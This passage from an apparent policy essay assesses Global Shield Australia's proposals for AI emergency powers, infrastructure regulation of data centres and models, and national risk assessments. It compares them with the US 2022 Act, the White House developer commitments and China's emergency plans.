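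Global Shield Australia's boldest request is that officials plan to use the powers before a crisis has fully developed, because AI failures and misuse can move fast. It concedes that early use would be complex and politically sensitive, and asks for criteria and thresholds in advance. These would be hard to set. If the minister ordered a hospital network to disconnect an AI system over a suspected flaw, the order would cause needless disruption if the suspicion proved wrong, but waiting for proof could mean acting only after an attack was over.

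Global Shield Australia would use the same infrastructure law to place demands on AI developers. It wants the law to cover data centres that train or host the most advanced models, and wants companies to treat AI hazards as material risks in their risk programmes. It also wants a way to regulate models themselves as critical infrastructure once society depends on them. The earlier submission also proposes a domestic industry to certify the AI that infrastructure owners use, with government support through procurement and co-funded trials.

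These are sensible demands for a country that imports most of its AI. They would let Australia regulate how hospitals and power companies use a foreign model, even if Australia had no influence over how the developer built it. Their main limit is that a model trained and hosted in the United States could still help someone attack Australia, and a rule about Australian data centres would not stop it.

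### Company duties and the state's own readiness

The voluntary White House commitments of September 2026 call for six AI developers to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by the end of the year.

Suppose attackers use a flaw in a popular AI agent to enter the control systems of several water companies over one weekend. A good safety team might have found the flaw before release, and a good auditor might have noticed that the developer had skipped a test, but neither can order a water company to disconnect its pumps or tell a hospital where to get water during the attack. Those are jobs for the government, and Global Shield's proposals on emergency powers, exercises and national assessment are meant to prepare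 it for them.

The proposals therefore cover something that the company duties leave out, and the same gap exists in the United States. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's written plans go further. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that Chinese national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response.

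Exercises in Canberra do not make a model safer, so preventing loss of control depends more on work inside the companies. Early use of emergency powers would also depend on that work, because a developer's own staff will often be the first to know that something is wrong. One way to connect the two would be to require safety teams and auditors to report serious findings to whoever holds the emergency powers.

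Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because the effectiveness of such measures remains uncertain. A survey of neglected contributors to global catastrophe, described by Cremades (2026), offers some support for strengthening the state itself. Weak state capacity ranked second of 15 issues, behind the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems, and Cremades argues that weak institutions make every other risk worse.

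### Whether assessments and plans change anything

A sceptic could say that Global Shield mostly asks governments to write documents, and the American record since 2022 offers a good deal of support for that view. Congress set a deadline for the first report, and the deadline passed without any obvious consequence. According to Founders Pledge, RAND's assessment then became the basis for the department's own report to Congress, and RAND found that the government had considerably more to do to understand and manage the risk. The other result that Founders Pledge names, the review of continuity plans, is also a document.

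In March 2025, less than five months after the assessment came out, President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy to replace the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one. He also shifted more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments. A risk-informed policy could make good use of RAND's work, so the order does not mean that officials rejected it. But the 2022 Act left a new administration free to change the policy that the assessment was meant to inform.

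Solomon's Swedish example suggests that money alone would not meet the sceptic's objection either, because a government with no agreed list of needs can spend it on whatever it already planned to buy. An assessment is useful when someone with a budget or a legal duty has to act on it.

On this test the Australian proposals are better than the 2022 Act. Infrastructure owners would have to use the national assessment in programmes that the law already requires, and the government can already order them to fix serious deficiencies in those programmes. Global Shield Australia also asks for more money and staff for the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, which would have to check the results. Without the extra resources, owners could cite the assessment in their paperwork without changing anything else.
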